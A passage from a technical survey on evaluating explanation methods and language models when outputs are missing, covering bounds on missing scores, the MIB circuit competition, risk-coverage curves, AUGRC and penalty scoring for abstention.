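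*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses the same arithmetic to estimate how well other ways of assigning reviewers to papers would have worked. Where an outcome is missing, such as a reviewer's rating of their own expertise, it fills in the lowest value on the scale and then the highest. It then widens the interval at both ends to allow for sampling error, which the range from 0.49 to 0.79 does not account for.

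For scores between 0 and 1, the width of the bounds equals the share of missing cases, here 0.30. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) derives the same result for the probability that an outcome falls below some level. A larger benchmark wouldn't narrow the bounds. As *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out, some members of a larger sample will have missing data too. With 10,000 cases and 70% coverage, the width would still be 0.30.

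The answered-only mean gives a single number because it makes the strong assumption that the unanswered cases would have scored like the answered ones. Researchers often make this kind of assumption, known as "missing at random". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that it may greatly reduce credibility. It would be hard to defend for B, because A's scores show that the cases B skipped are much harder.

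Researchers can also make weaker assumptions, which narrow the bounds without reducing them to a single number.

| Assumption about B's missing scores | B's all-case mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 to 0.79 |
| B would do no better on hard cases than on easy ones | 0.49 to 0.70 |
| B would do no better than A on hard cases | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| B would do as well on hard cases as on easy ones | 0.70 |

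A's mean of 0.60 lies inside the widest range for B's mean, so without assumptions either method could be better. B would overtake A if it averaged more than 0.37 on the hard cases, where A averaged 0.32. That is possible, but B scored slightly lower than A on the easy cases, so a claim that it would beat A on the hard ones needs a reason. Under the third assumption, A has the higher mean whatever B's exact score is.

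High coverage can settle the ranking without any assumption about the unanswered cases. If B kept its mean of 0.70 while answering more cases, its worst-case score would pass 0.60 once coverage passed 86%. At very low coverage, the bounds are too wide to be much use. Anchors explained about 4% of predictions on the Volvo IT logs, and about half of those explanations were sufficient. With unlimited time, its success rate over all predictions could therefore have been anywhere from 2% to 98%. This range accurately reflects how little the experiment showed about the other predictions.

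### Missing entries in the circuit competition

The same problem occurs when a benchmark averages scores over tasks and some methods have no score for some tasks. Many entries are missing from the results of the circuit competition that Arad and colleagues ran on MIB. Their table of CPR scores (the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better) has 11 columns, each for one task and one model.

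One entry from Nikankin and colleagues, "ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping", combines their integer linear program and their filter for unstable edges with a positive-negative ratio (PNR), which reserves a set share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. It has scores in nine of the 11 columns, lacking those for the easy and challenging science questions with Llama-3.1. The strongest baseline, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG-inputs), has scores in all 11.

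Arad and colleagues' table has no averages, so the next table calculates them from the individual scores.

| Columns in the average | ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping | EAP-IG-inputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method's own columns | 1.74 | 1.56 | 0.18 |
| The nine they share | 1.74 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
| All 11, with blanks scored 0.25 | 1.47 | 1.56 | −0.09 |

Averaging each method over its own columns gives the new entry a lead of 0.18 over EAP-IG-inputs. On the nine shared columns the lead is 0.06, so the other 0.12, two thirds of the apparent lead, comes from the missing columns. EAP-IG-inputs averaged 1.68 on the nine shared columns and 1.01 on the two that the new entry lacks. The inflation formula also gives 0.12, as 2/11 × (1.68 − 1.01).

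The last row fills the two blanks with 0.25, the CPR of a submission that is empty at every size below the full model, and this reverses the ranking. CPR has no upper limit, so there is no best-case value to fill in instead. The new entry would stay ahead over all 11 columns if it averaged more than 0.76 on the two it lacks. It probably would have, since it beat the baseline on seven of the nine shared columns, but confirming this would require running it.

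The gaps may reflect computing limits rather than failure. Nikankin and colleagues worked on a subset of models and tasks because integer linear programs scale poorly with the number of edges, and Llama-3.1 is the largest model in the benchmark. Arad and colleagues suggest memory, running time, or limited access to GPUs before the deadline as possible reasons for missing entries. Filling in 0.25 would therefore judge the method's explanations harshly. But the reason for a gap doesn't change the inflation formula, and averaging each method over only the columns where it has results is misleading even if none of the gaps reflect failure.

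Leaving columns out can also put a method at a disadvantage. The competition required only three pairings, which were the name task with GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5, and the object-colour questions with Qwen-2.5. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, ran only those three. Their best entry, a hybrid that averages the edge scores from four methods, has a mean CPR of 1.83, which is 0.10 above the own-column average of ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping. On the three columns they share, the hybrid leads by 0.29. The gap is smaller in the own-column averages because ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping scores 1.55 on the shared columns but 1.83 on its other six, which raises its average. Mondorf and colleagues avoid the problem in their own paper by averaging every method over the same three columns.

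ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping and EAP-IG-inputs tie at 1.55 on those three columns. The difference between them is 0.18, 0.06 or zero, depending on which columns are included. Comparing methods on a shared set of pairings is fair for those pairings, but a small set may not represent the whole benchmark.

The baseline scores may also come from the wrong test set. Arad and colleagues label their CPR table as results on the private test set, but the EAP-IG-inputs row matches the public-test scores that Mueller and colleagues published. With Mueller and colleagues' private scores, ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping leads by 0.27 when each method is averaged over its own columns and by 0.09 when both are averaged over the columns they share. The private scores are uncertain too, since Mueller and colleagues give EAP-IG-inputs 1.61 for the object-colour questions with Qwen-2.5, while Mondorf and colleagues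 give it 1.15. The missing columns exaggerate the lead whether the baseline uses public or private scores, but a lead of a few hundredths isn't strong evidence that one method is better.

Readers can make the fairer comparison on MIB's leaderboard. Mueller and colleagues designed its "Average" column to update when a reader filters by model or task. They say one reason is that some methods take too much compute to run everywhere. If a reader filters to the model-task pairings that both methods have, the two averages cover the same columns, but a reader who sorts the unfiltered table could be comparing averages over different columns.

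The simplest solution is to run every method on the same cases. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its circuit method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on 12 pairings and sums 1 − CMD for each method. The totals are 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr. Because both methods ran on the same 12 pairings, the sum and the mean rank them the same way. If one method had lacked a pairing, the missing result would have counted as 0 in the sum but been left out of the mean.

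### Estimating the missing scores

Evaluators can't always afford to run every test, and large comparisons of AI systems usually have gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected public scores for 188 language models on 316 benchmarks and found only 4,493 of the 59,408 possible scores, or 7.6%. Popular models and benchmarks are over-represented, so the missing scores aren't a random sample. The study predicts missing scores from the existing ones, which works best when a few underlying factors explain most of the variation. Predicting scores this way would be risky for an explanation method that failed only on large models, because its scores on small models would not show the problem.

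Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* that discarding data or ignoring tasks can bias an evaluation of language systems. They estimate ranks instead of scores. For each task, their method considers every complete ranking consistent with the known results. If system 1 beat system 2 and system 3 has no score, system 3 could be first, second or third, so it beats system 1 in one of the three possible rankings and system 2 in two. The method adds up these proportions over all tasks to get a final ranking.

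Ranks have an advantage for CPR because its typical values vary a lot between columns. EAP-IG-inputs scores 3.20 on the name task with Gemma-2 and 0.98 on the challenging science questions with Llama-3.1, so the name task has much more influence on a plain average. If we ranked only ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping and EAP-IG-inputs, each blank would count as half a win for both, and ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping would win by 8 to 3.

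Half a win is a reasonable guess if a team ran out of computing time, but it is too generous if an explanation method can choose when to answer. A developer who expected to lose on some task could skip it and get half a win instead of none. This is a reason not to apply Himmi and colleagues' method to abstentions. The objection doesn't apply to their own use of it, because they designed it for systems that researchers couldn't evaluate.

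### Exclusions that depend on the model and exclusions that depend on the method

Some exclusions depend only on the target model, the model being explained, so they remove the same cases for every explanation method. For example, GPT-2 Small gets 30% of MIB's object-colour questions right when it has to choose among the four options, and guessing would get 25%. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) leaves out this combination of model and task on the grounds that the model has no circuit for the task.

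The competition's requirement of 75% accuracy works the same way. Under the same scoring, Gemma-2 gets 79% of the easy science questions right and Qwen-2.5 gets 73%, so the benchmark includes Gemma-2 but excludes Qwen-2.5. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but it excludes Qwen-2.5 for every method, so no method gains an advantage. In MIB's other track, which tests whether methods can find where a model represents a particular variable, Mueller and colleagues also drop individual inputs that the model gets wrong.

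Target-based exclusions restrict every method's score to the same smaller set of cases. In the 100-case example, suppose the model gets 20 of the 30 hard cases wrong and the benchmark drops them. If A averages 0.32 on both those 20 and the other 10 hard cases, its mean rises from 0.60 to 0.67. B's mean, with blanks scored 0, rises from 0.49 to 0.61. Both means now describe the same 80 cases, and the results are fair as long as the benchmark presents them as results for inputs that the model gets right.

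A benchmark that includes only tasks the model can do may not support the claim a reader needs. An auditor often wants to know why a model made a mistake, and a benchmark without mistakes can't show which method would help. Leaving out the tasks a model can't do also removes cases where an explanation method might return nothing.

Other exclusions depend on the explanation method. Mueller and colleagues tested uniform gradient sampling, which learns a probability that each edge belongs in the circuit. On the larger models, it needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte GPU has, even when processing one example at a time. They also left out results that would take more than a week to compute. They call their time limit arbitrary, but only slow methods lose columns because of it. If large models also tend to produce lower scores, averaging each method over only the columns it has results for will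 favour the slow methods.

A benchmark designer can tell the two kinds of exclusion apart by checking whether every method would have the same blank. The same check works for undefined metrics. If ablating every component leaves the model's logit difference unchanged, the denominator of the faithfulness formula is zero for every circuit, so dropping that prompt treats all methods alike as long as they use the same ablation. In the Quantus example, a score became NaN when a small change to the image altered the model's prediction. Whether the prediction changes depends on the model and the change to the image, so all methods will have the same blanks if the benchmark makes the same changes for each.

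Precision on an empty circuit and relevance mass accuracy on an all-zero map are both 0/0 because of what the method returned, and another method may score well on the same case. Dropping these cases only for the method that returned nothing biases the comparison. If the benchmark drops them for every method, all methods are averaged over the same cases, but the others lose their scores wherever one method failed.

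Benchmark designers can prevent some confusion by finalizing the target-based exclusions before running any explanation method. They could publish the list of remaining cases and calculate each method's coverage from it. In the example with 80 remaining cases, B's coverage is 70/80 = 87.5%, and it returns nothing for the 10 hard cases that the model got right.

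## What can selective prediction contribute?

Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning concerned with systems that can decline to answer. Researchers have studied it since the 1950s, mostly for classifiers, and have developed several ways to score a system that abstains. These scoring methods assume that the system has a prediction for every input, even the ones it declines, but an explanation method that returns nothing may have no explanation to withhold.

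### Costs, coverage and risk

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for abstaining. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises it, Chow's model assigns one penalty to an error and another to an abstention. The classifier should abstain whenever the expected penalty for predicting is higher than the penalty for abstaining. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong diagnosis and 1 for a referral to a doctor. If the classifier is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty for predicting is 10(1 − *p*), so it should predict only when *p* is above 0.9.

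Often nobody knows what the costs are. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a system by two other quantities instead. Their selective classifier is a pair (*f*, *g*), where *f* makes predictions and *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system answers on input *x* and 0 if it abstains. With a loss ℓ between 0 (right) and 1 (wrong), coverage and selective risk are

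$$\Phi = \mathbb{E}[g(X)] \qquad\qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi}$$

On a benchmark, selective risk is the average error on the cases the system answers. If a case's error is 1 minus its score, selective risk is 1 minus the mean score on the answered cases.

El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a classifier can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting every input. (Strictly, its selective risk is then 0/0, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines it only when the system answers at least one case.) They therefore asked how many inputs a classifier can answer if it must never be wrong. Their strategy answers only when every candidate classifier that fits the training data gives the same answer. If there are finitely many candidates and one is perfect, the share of inputs it rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/*m* for *m* training examples. With infinitely many candidates,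 there may be no such guarantee. For linear classifiers, some data would force any error-free system to reject every input.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied these ideas to image classifiers. The system answers only when the network's confidence in its prediction reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

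The curve depends on both the predictions and how well the confidences rank them. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence measures for the same network. At 60% coverage, the network's highest class probability gave an error rate of 10%, while a measure based on repeated noisy runs gave more than 20%. They also let the user choose a maximum error rate. With a limit of 1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their system classified 78.6% of test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

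### A ten-case example

Suppose classifier P answers ten questions. The table lists them in order of P's confidence, highest first, and each row gives the selective risk if P answers only that question and those above it.

| Case | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 | 0 |
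| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.85 | wrong | 50% | 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.70 | wrong | 70% | 3 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.65 | right | 80% | 3 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.60 | wrong | 90% | 4 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.55 | right | 100% | 4 | 0.40 |

The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it as the mean of the selective risks, which here is 2.63/10 = 0.263. P's AURC would be 0.113 if its four errors had the lowest confidences, and would average 0.4 if the order were random. P's confidences are therefore useful but far from ideal.

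Other papers compute the area slightly differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range from 1/*n* to 1, which would give P an area of 0.270. The difference is negligible on a large benchmark, but it is a reason not to compare areas across papers when the number of cases is small.

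### Does the curve hide the dropped cases?

The objection that the selective prediction literature inflates scores by dropping hard cases is correct for selective risk on its own. P could report an error rate of zero by answering only three questions out of ten, and readers couldn't tell from that rate that it had skipped the other seven.

The objection fails once coverage is reported too. "No errors at 30% coverage" is a true and useful description of P, and multiplying risk by coverage gives the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly. Researchers also often fix one of the two quantities before comparing systems, which avoids rewarding a system for an undisclosed drop in coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both ways of doing this, which are to set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or to set a minimum coverage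 and look for the lowest risk.

The area is harder still to inflate by abstaining, because it doesn't depend on where the system sets its threshold. P has to submit a prediction and a confidence for all ten cases, and all of them count. P can improve the area only by making better predictions or ranking them better.

### Generalized risk

The area under the risk-coverage curve has a different weakness. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) show that it gives far too much weight to errors with high confidence. An error on the most confident case counts in every selective risk, including those averaged over only a few cases. In a ten-case benchmark, that error has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 = 2.93, while an error on the least confident case has a weight of 0.1.

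The imbalance grows with the size of the benchmark. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the weight on an error as −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of cases with lower confidence. This weight grows without limit as *G* approaches 1. With 10,000 cases, an error on the most confident case counts about 14 times as much as an error on a case in the middle of the confidence ranking.

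Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, which divides by the number of all cases instead of the number of answered ones:

$$\text{generalized risk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i\, g_i = \text{coverage} \times \text{selective risk}$$

They call the area under its curve AUGRC. When every answer is simply right or wrong, it equals

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

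where *a* is accuracy and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Under this measure, an error at the top counts only about twice as much as one in the middle.

Now add classifier Q, which is wrong on its most confident case and on its two least confident ones.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 4, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 9, 10 |
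| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.263 | 0.324 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.170 | 0.115 |

Q is more accurate than P and ranks its answers better. Q also has the better AUGRC, but P has the better AURC because of a single error at the top of Q's ranking.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. One of the two systems they compared had higher accuracy and a better ranking but a worse AURC. Just four of its 446 errors caused the early peaks in its curve. The images behind such high-confidence errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the system may not have been at fault. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence measures on five of six datasets. AURC is still in use, for example in *ShiftGuard* (2026) and the Pap smear study.

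Generalized risk is safe to use only across a whole risk-coverage curve. At a single threshold, it counts an abstention as no error, so a system that never answers gets a perfect score of 0. The area under the curve avoids this problem because the curve always ends at full coverage, where generalized risk equals the overall error rate.

### Curves that stop early

A classifier makes its prediction before the threshold is applied, so researchers can always lower the threshold and see the withheld predictions. Some explanation methods allow the same check. For example, the system by Stradiotti and colleagues withholds explanations that it rates as poor, but a benchmark could request them anyway and plot explanation quality against the share of cases explained, up to all of them.

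When Anchors runs out of time, there is no withheld explanation to score, so its risk-coverage curve on the Volvo IT logs would stop at about 4% coverage. The curve would also stop before full coverage for any method that crashes or finds no counterfactual, and completing it requires an assumption about the error on the missing cases.

Suppose P were an explanation method that returned nothing for cases 8, 9 and 10. These cases go at the end of the curve, because no threshold would make P return an explanation for them.

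| Treatment of the three missing cases | AURC |
|---|---|
| Average the seven points that exist | 0.202 |
| Assume all three would be right | 0.242 |
| Assume all three would be wrong | 0.307 |

Dropping the missing part of P's curve gives a better area than assuming three perfect explanations in its place. The remaining part is the low-coverage end, where P's most confident answers keep the risk down. P has already made three errors by case 7, so its risk at full coverage would be 0.3 even with three perfect answers. A benchmark that averages over whatever curve each method has will therefore favour methods whose curves stop earliest.

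The bounds are a better choice than comparing methods only up to the coverage that all of them reach, because the bounds use all of the data. The restricted comparison would be fair, but one method with very low coverage would remove most of the curve for all the others.

### Missing confidences and uncertain errors

A curve also requires the method to rank its answers by confidence, which many explanation methods don't report. Language-model researchers have the same difficulty with models they can reach only through a company's interface. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranks responses by giving every answer a score of 1 and every refusal a score of 0.

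If a method gives no confidences, all its answers tie. *ShiftGuard* handles ties by averaging the risk over random orderings of the tied cases, so that the result doesn't depend on the order of the file. When every answer ties, this average is the same at every coverage, so the curve is a horizontal line at the method's answered-only error and stops at the method's coverage. Those two numbers fully describe the curve, so there is no point in drawing it.

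Some explanation methods produce numbers that could serve as confidence scores. Anchors estimates the precision of each rule, and the resampling technique of Nikankin and colleagues gives a confidence interval for each edge in a circuit. The scores don't have to be probabilities, because Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that an ideal confidence function rank answers with lower loss first. A benchmark would have to test whether precision estimates or confidence intervals rank explanations well.

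The target model's confidence in its prediction is a poor substitute for confidence in the explanation, because a classifier can be almost certain of a prediction while the explanation is worthless, as with Grad-CAM's dark heatmaps.

Combining confidences from different tasks can also be misleading. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* describes five trained versions of a classifier, each calibrated separately, and reports that the area for the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five areas, because a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing in each version. An explanation method's confidences on an arithmetic task and a reading task may be even less comparable. Plotting a separate curve for each task avoids the problem.

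An explanation's error is also less certain than a classifier's. A benchmark can check a classifier's prediction against a label, but it can measure an explanation's error only through a proxy, such as 1 minus faithfulness, and different metrics can give the same explanation different errors. One of Wu and Barez's circuits had a normalized faithfulness of 2.15, so its error would be −1.15, below the minimum of 0 in these definitions. Their bounded score, NDF, would give the same circuit an error of 1.

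Errors in the proxy are another reason to prefer generalized risk for explanations. If four doubtful images can distort the AURC of a classifier on CIFAR-10, where most labels are reliable, a few bad measurements could easily do the same to an explanation benchmark. Traub and colleagues also expect graded errors to worsen the weakness of AURC, because their values vary more than right and wrong answers.

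### Penalties for wrong answers

Chow's costs lead to another approach, which needs neither a curve nor a confidence from every method. A benchmark can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer. A system that is right with probability *p* gets an expected score from answering of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). A benchmark designer who wants systems to answer only above some confidence *t* can set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

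$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 requires 3, and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9. (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but their own formula gives 3.)

Suppose classifier P knows the rule and answers whenever its confidence is above *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Mean score |
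|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.75, P would have scored higher by never answering. Its confidence averaged 0.91 on the six questions it answered, but it got only four right. Penalty scoring therefore tests whether confidences are accurate as probabilities, while AURC and AUGRC test only their order.

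For explanations the rule has to work with graded scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a penalty of *L* creates the same incentives as giving *t* points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second version is simply an all-case mean with a fill score of *t*. It extends to any explanation score *S* between 0 and 1, and subtracting *t* and rescaling gives the penalty version:

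$$\text{explanation: } \frac{S-t}{1-t} \qquad\qquad \text{empty result: } 0$$

Returning an explanation is worthwhile when its expected score is above *t*. If *t* is 0.6, an explanation with a score of 0.9 gets 0.75 and one with a score of 0.3 gets −0.75.

The fill score acts as a threshold for withholding explanations. A benchmark that fills blanks with 0.6 rewards developers for withholding any explanation they expect to score below 0.6, while a fill score of 0 gives them no reason to withhold any.

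Existing circuit metrics already set such a threshold implicitly. NDF gives an empty circuit 0 and can't score any circuit lower, so its penalty for a bad circuit is 0, and so is its threshold. Without the cap, the bad circuit from Wu and Barez's third question would score −1.57. That penalty of 1.57 gives a threshold of 1.57/2.57 = 0.61, as in the earlier calculation.

Penalties can also settle the comparison between Anchors and the self-explaining network on the Volvo IT logs. For every 100 predictions, Anchors gave about 2.22 explanations that Bassan and colleagues verified as sufficient and 2.04 that they did not, while the network gave 48.01 and 51.99. If each explanation not verified as sufficient counts as wrong, the totals are 2.22 − 2.04*L* for Anchors and 48.01 − 51.99*L* for the network. The network scores higher for thresholds below 48%, and Anchors is the best choice between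 48% and 52%. Above 52%, both totals are negative, so returning no explanations is better than using either method. With the network's better result of 60.59%, from the narrower hyperparameter search, Anchors is not the best choice at any threshold.

### Do penalties work?

The strongest evidence for penalties comes from language models. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep stating plausible falsehoods partly because benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer gets 1 and everything else gets 0, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

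A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect. These are the results from the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Its rate of right answers is 4.6 points higher and its rate of wrong answers is 56 points higher. If a right answer scores one point, any penalty above 4.6/56 = 0.08 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score whenever the answer has more than about an 8% chance of being right. Few users would want an answer that unlikely to be right, so nearly any reasonable penalty ranks GPT-5-mini first.

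Both papers recommend stating the scoring rule in the question. Without it, a model that abstains often scores best under some penalties, and one that rarely abstains scores best under others. Stating the rule lets a model adjust how often it abstains, so the same model can score best under every penalty. When the instructions stated that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of questions unanswered, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

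Kalai and colleagues also tested whether penalties would encourage developers to adopt a safeguard that asks a model each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They tried it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every score, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who cared about the leaderboard would therefore adopt the safeguard only under the penalty.

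The main objection, made in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), is that incentives can't help language models because they have no way to detect when an answer lacks a factual basis. On this view, a model that learns to abstain has only learned another pattern of text. The experiments partly contradict this. Using disagreement between two answers as a signal improved scores on every model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for abstaining during training could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. But the disagreement signal is weak. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models in the 2026 experiment had negative scores without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering.

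The objection is more serious for explanation methods. A benchmark can state the penalty in a language model's instructions, but Anchors and circuit searches don't take instructions, so their developers have to build in a confidence estimate and a setting for *t*, and the benchmark has to announce *t* before they submit. The penalty can change the rank of a method with no confidence estimate, but not which explanations it returns. A simple first attempt at an estimate would be to run the method twice and abstain when the explanations disagree, although a method can be consistently wrong.

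A single penalty also treats all errors alike. Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and they accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold because the real harm depends on who is using the answer. Lei and colleagues instead estimate a separate cost *L* for each of 15,000 questions by having language models judge which failures would be worst. Half of the questions have no proper answer, and refusing one of those earns 1 point, the same as a right answer. Refusing a question that does have an answer costs *C*. Answering is then worthwhile when *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ −*C*, which gives

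$$p \ge \frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

With an error penalty of 5, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83, if needless refusals carry no penalty, but 0.5 if they carry the penalty of 2 that Lei and colleagues use.

Under this scoring, a system that solves more problems can still score lower. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it refused only 62% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Its overall score was slightly lower, at 0.730 to GPT-5's 0.735.

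An explanation benchmark with null cases could use the same scheme. Penalizing misses discourages methods from returning nothing too often, which the simpler penalty rule does not do. The penalties for individual errors would be harder to transfer. A judge can imagine what happens when someone acts on a wrong drug dose, but the harm from a wrong circuit depends on what an auditor would have done with it.

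## How do explanation studies report the cases they could not explain?

Explanation studies rarely use the penalties or risk-coverage curves of selective prediction, and how they report failures depends on the kind of explanation. Counterfactual studies have reported success rates for years, because a search for a counterfactual either succeeds or fails. Readers of circuit studies often have to use a dash in a table or a filter in the description of an experiment to work out which cases are missing.

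### Success rates in counterfactual explanation

*NICE* (2021) defines coverage as the percentage of inputs for which a method finds a valid counterfactual. These are some of its average results for two kinds of target model:

| Method | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 32.4% | 35.5% |
| CBR | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| SEDC | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| NICE | 100% | 100% |

NICE always returns an explanation, because it starts from a real data point that the model already puts in the other class. The NICE paper argues that nobody can predict which inputs the other methods will fail on, so they can't be used where every decision needs an explanation.

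*On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) found even lower rates for some methods. On five datasets with random forests, NeMe succeeded on 3% to 14% of inputs and LORE on 20% to 68%, while DiCE and the paper's own method, CoGS, always succeeded. On one dataset, LORE's success rate averaged 60% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across five splits of the data.

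Running several methods and choosing among their results can raise coverage, since the ensemble fails only when every method does. If five methods each failed independently on 30% of inputs, all five would fail together on about 0.2%. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) tested an ensemble on four datasets about credit, income and criminal justice. The ensemble was the only method in the comparison that always found an actionable counterfactual, meaning one that the person could act on. The study reports coverage alongside its quality measures. It also gives each method an average rank, which is less informative because good ranks on the other measures can hide a poor rank on coverage.

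Definitions of coverage vary. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) proposed coverage as a standard benchmark metric, but counted only good counterfactuals, such as those that change at most three features. If 73 of a method's 100 candidates change the model's decision, but only 40 of those change three features or fewer, its coverage is 40% by this definition instead of 73%. The stricter definition is probably the most useful to someone who needs an explanation, but it combines whether a method returned an explanation with how good the explanation was.

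### Average distance over the counterfactuals found

Counterfactual studies also report how far each counterfactual is from the original input, because a small change is easier to act on. A failed search produces no counterfactual to measure, so the average distance usually covers only the successes.

A method's average distance can get worse when it explains more inputs. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) compares two simple baselines that look for a nearby data point in the other class. The second covers many more inputs than the first but has a worse average distance, which the paper attributes to the extra counterfactuals in the calculation. As an invented example, suppose a method finds counterfactuals at a distance of 1 for 50 easy inputs, and an improved version finds the same 50 plus another 30 at a distance of 3. The average distance rises from 1 to 140/80 = 1.75, although no explanation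 got worse and 30 more inputs have one.

The same problem makes the distances in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* hard to compare. The paper concludes that GrSp generally finds closer counterfactuals than DiCE, but on one dataset GrSp succeeded on only 30% of inputs and DiCE on all of them. If GrSp succeeds mainly where a counterfactual is close by, its average distance would be shorter even if DiCE did equally well on those inputs. Comparing the two on the inputs where both succeeded would show whether this explains GrSp's advantage.

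Kostrzewa and Zięba handle failures more carefully in their 2026 benchmark, which tests whether counterfactuals survive a change to the model. Their end-to-end figure, which includes failed requests, changes the ranking. On wine-quality data, 93.1% of ROAR-LIME's valid counterfactuals survived on average, which would put it close to RNCE, one of the most robust methods. Its end-to-end figure is 67.8%, below a nearest-neighbour baseline that isn't designed for robustness. They also point out that the original evaluations of these methods differ in whether their scores include failed requests, so the published numbers aren't comparable.

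Their distance measure still covers only valid counterfactuals. APΔS had the closest counterfactuals on every dataset, but it also timed out on 9.6% of requests on breast-cancer data. The omission probably matters little here, because the missing counterfactuals would have to be more than 11 times as far away as the others for APΔS's true average distance to be twice the published one. APΔS also had the closest counterfactuals on the three datasets where it answered every request.

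### Methods that reject their own explanations

Stradiotti and colleagues check the explanations withheld by REX, their classifier for explanation quality. They vary the share of cases it rejects from 1% to 25% and report the percentage of poor explanations among both the accepted and the rejected cases. The percentage among the rejected cases shows whether REX withholds mostly poor explanations or many good ones as well.

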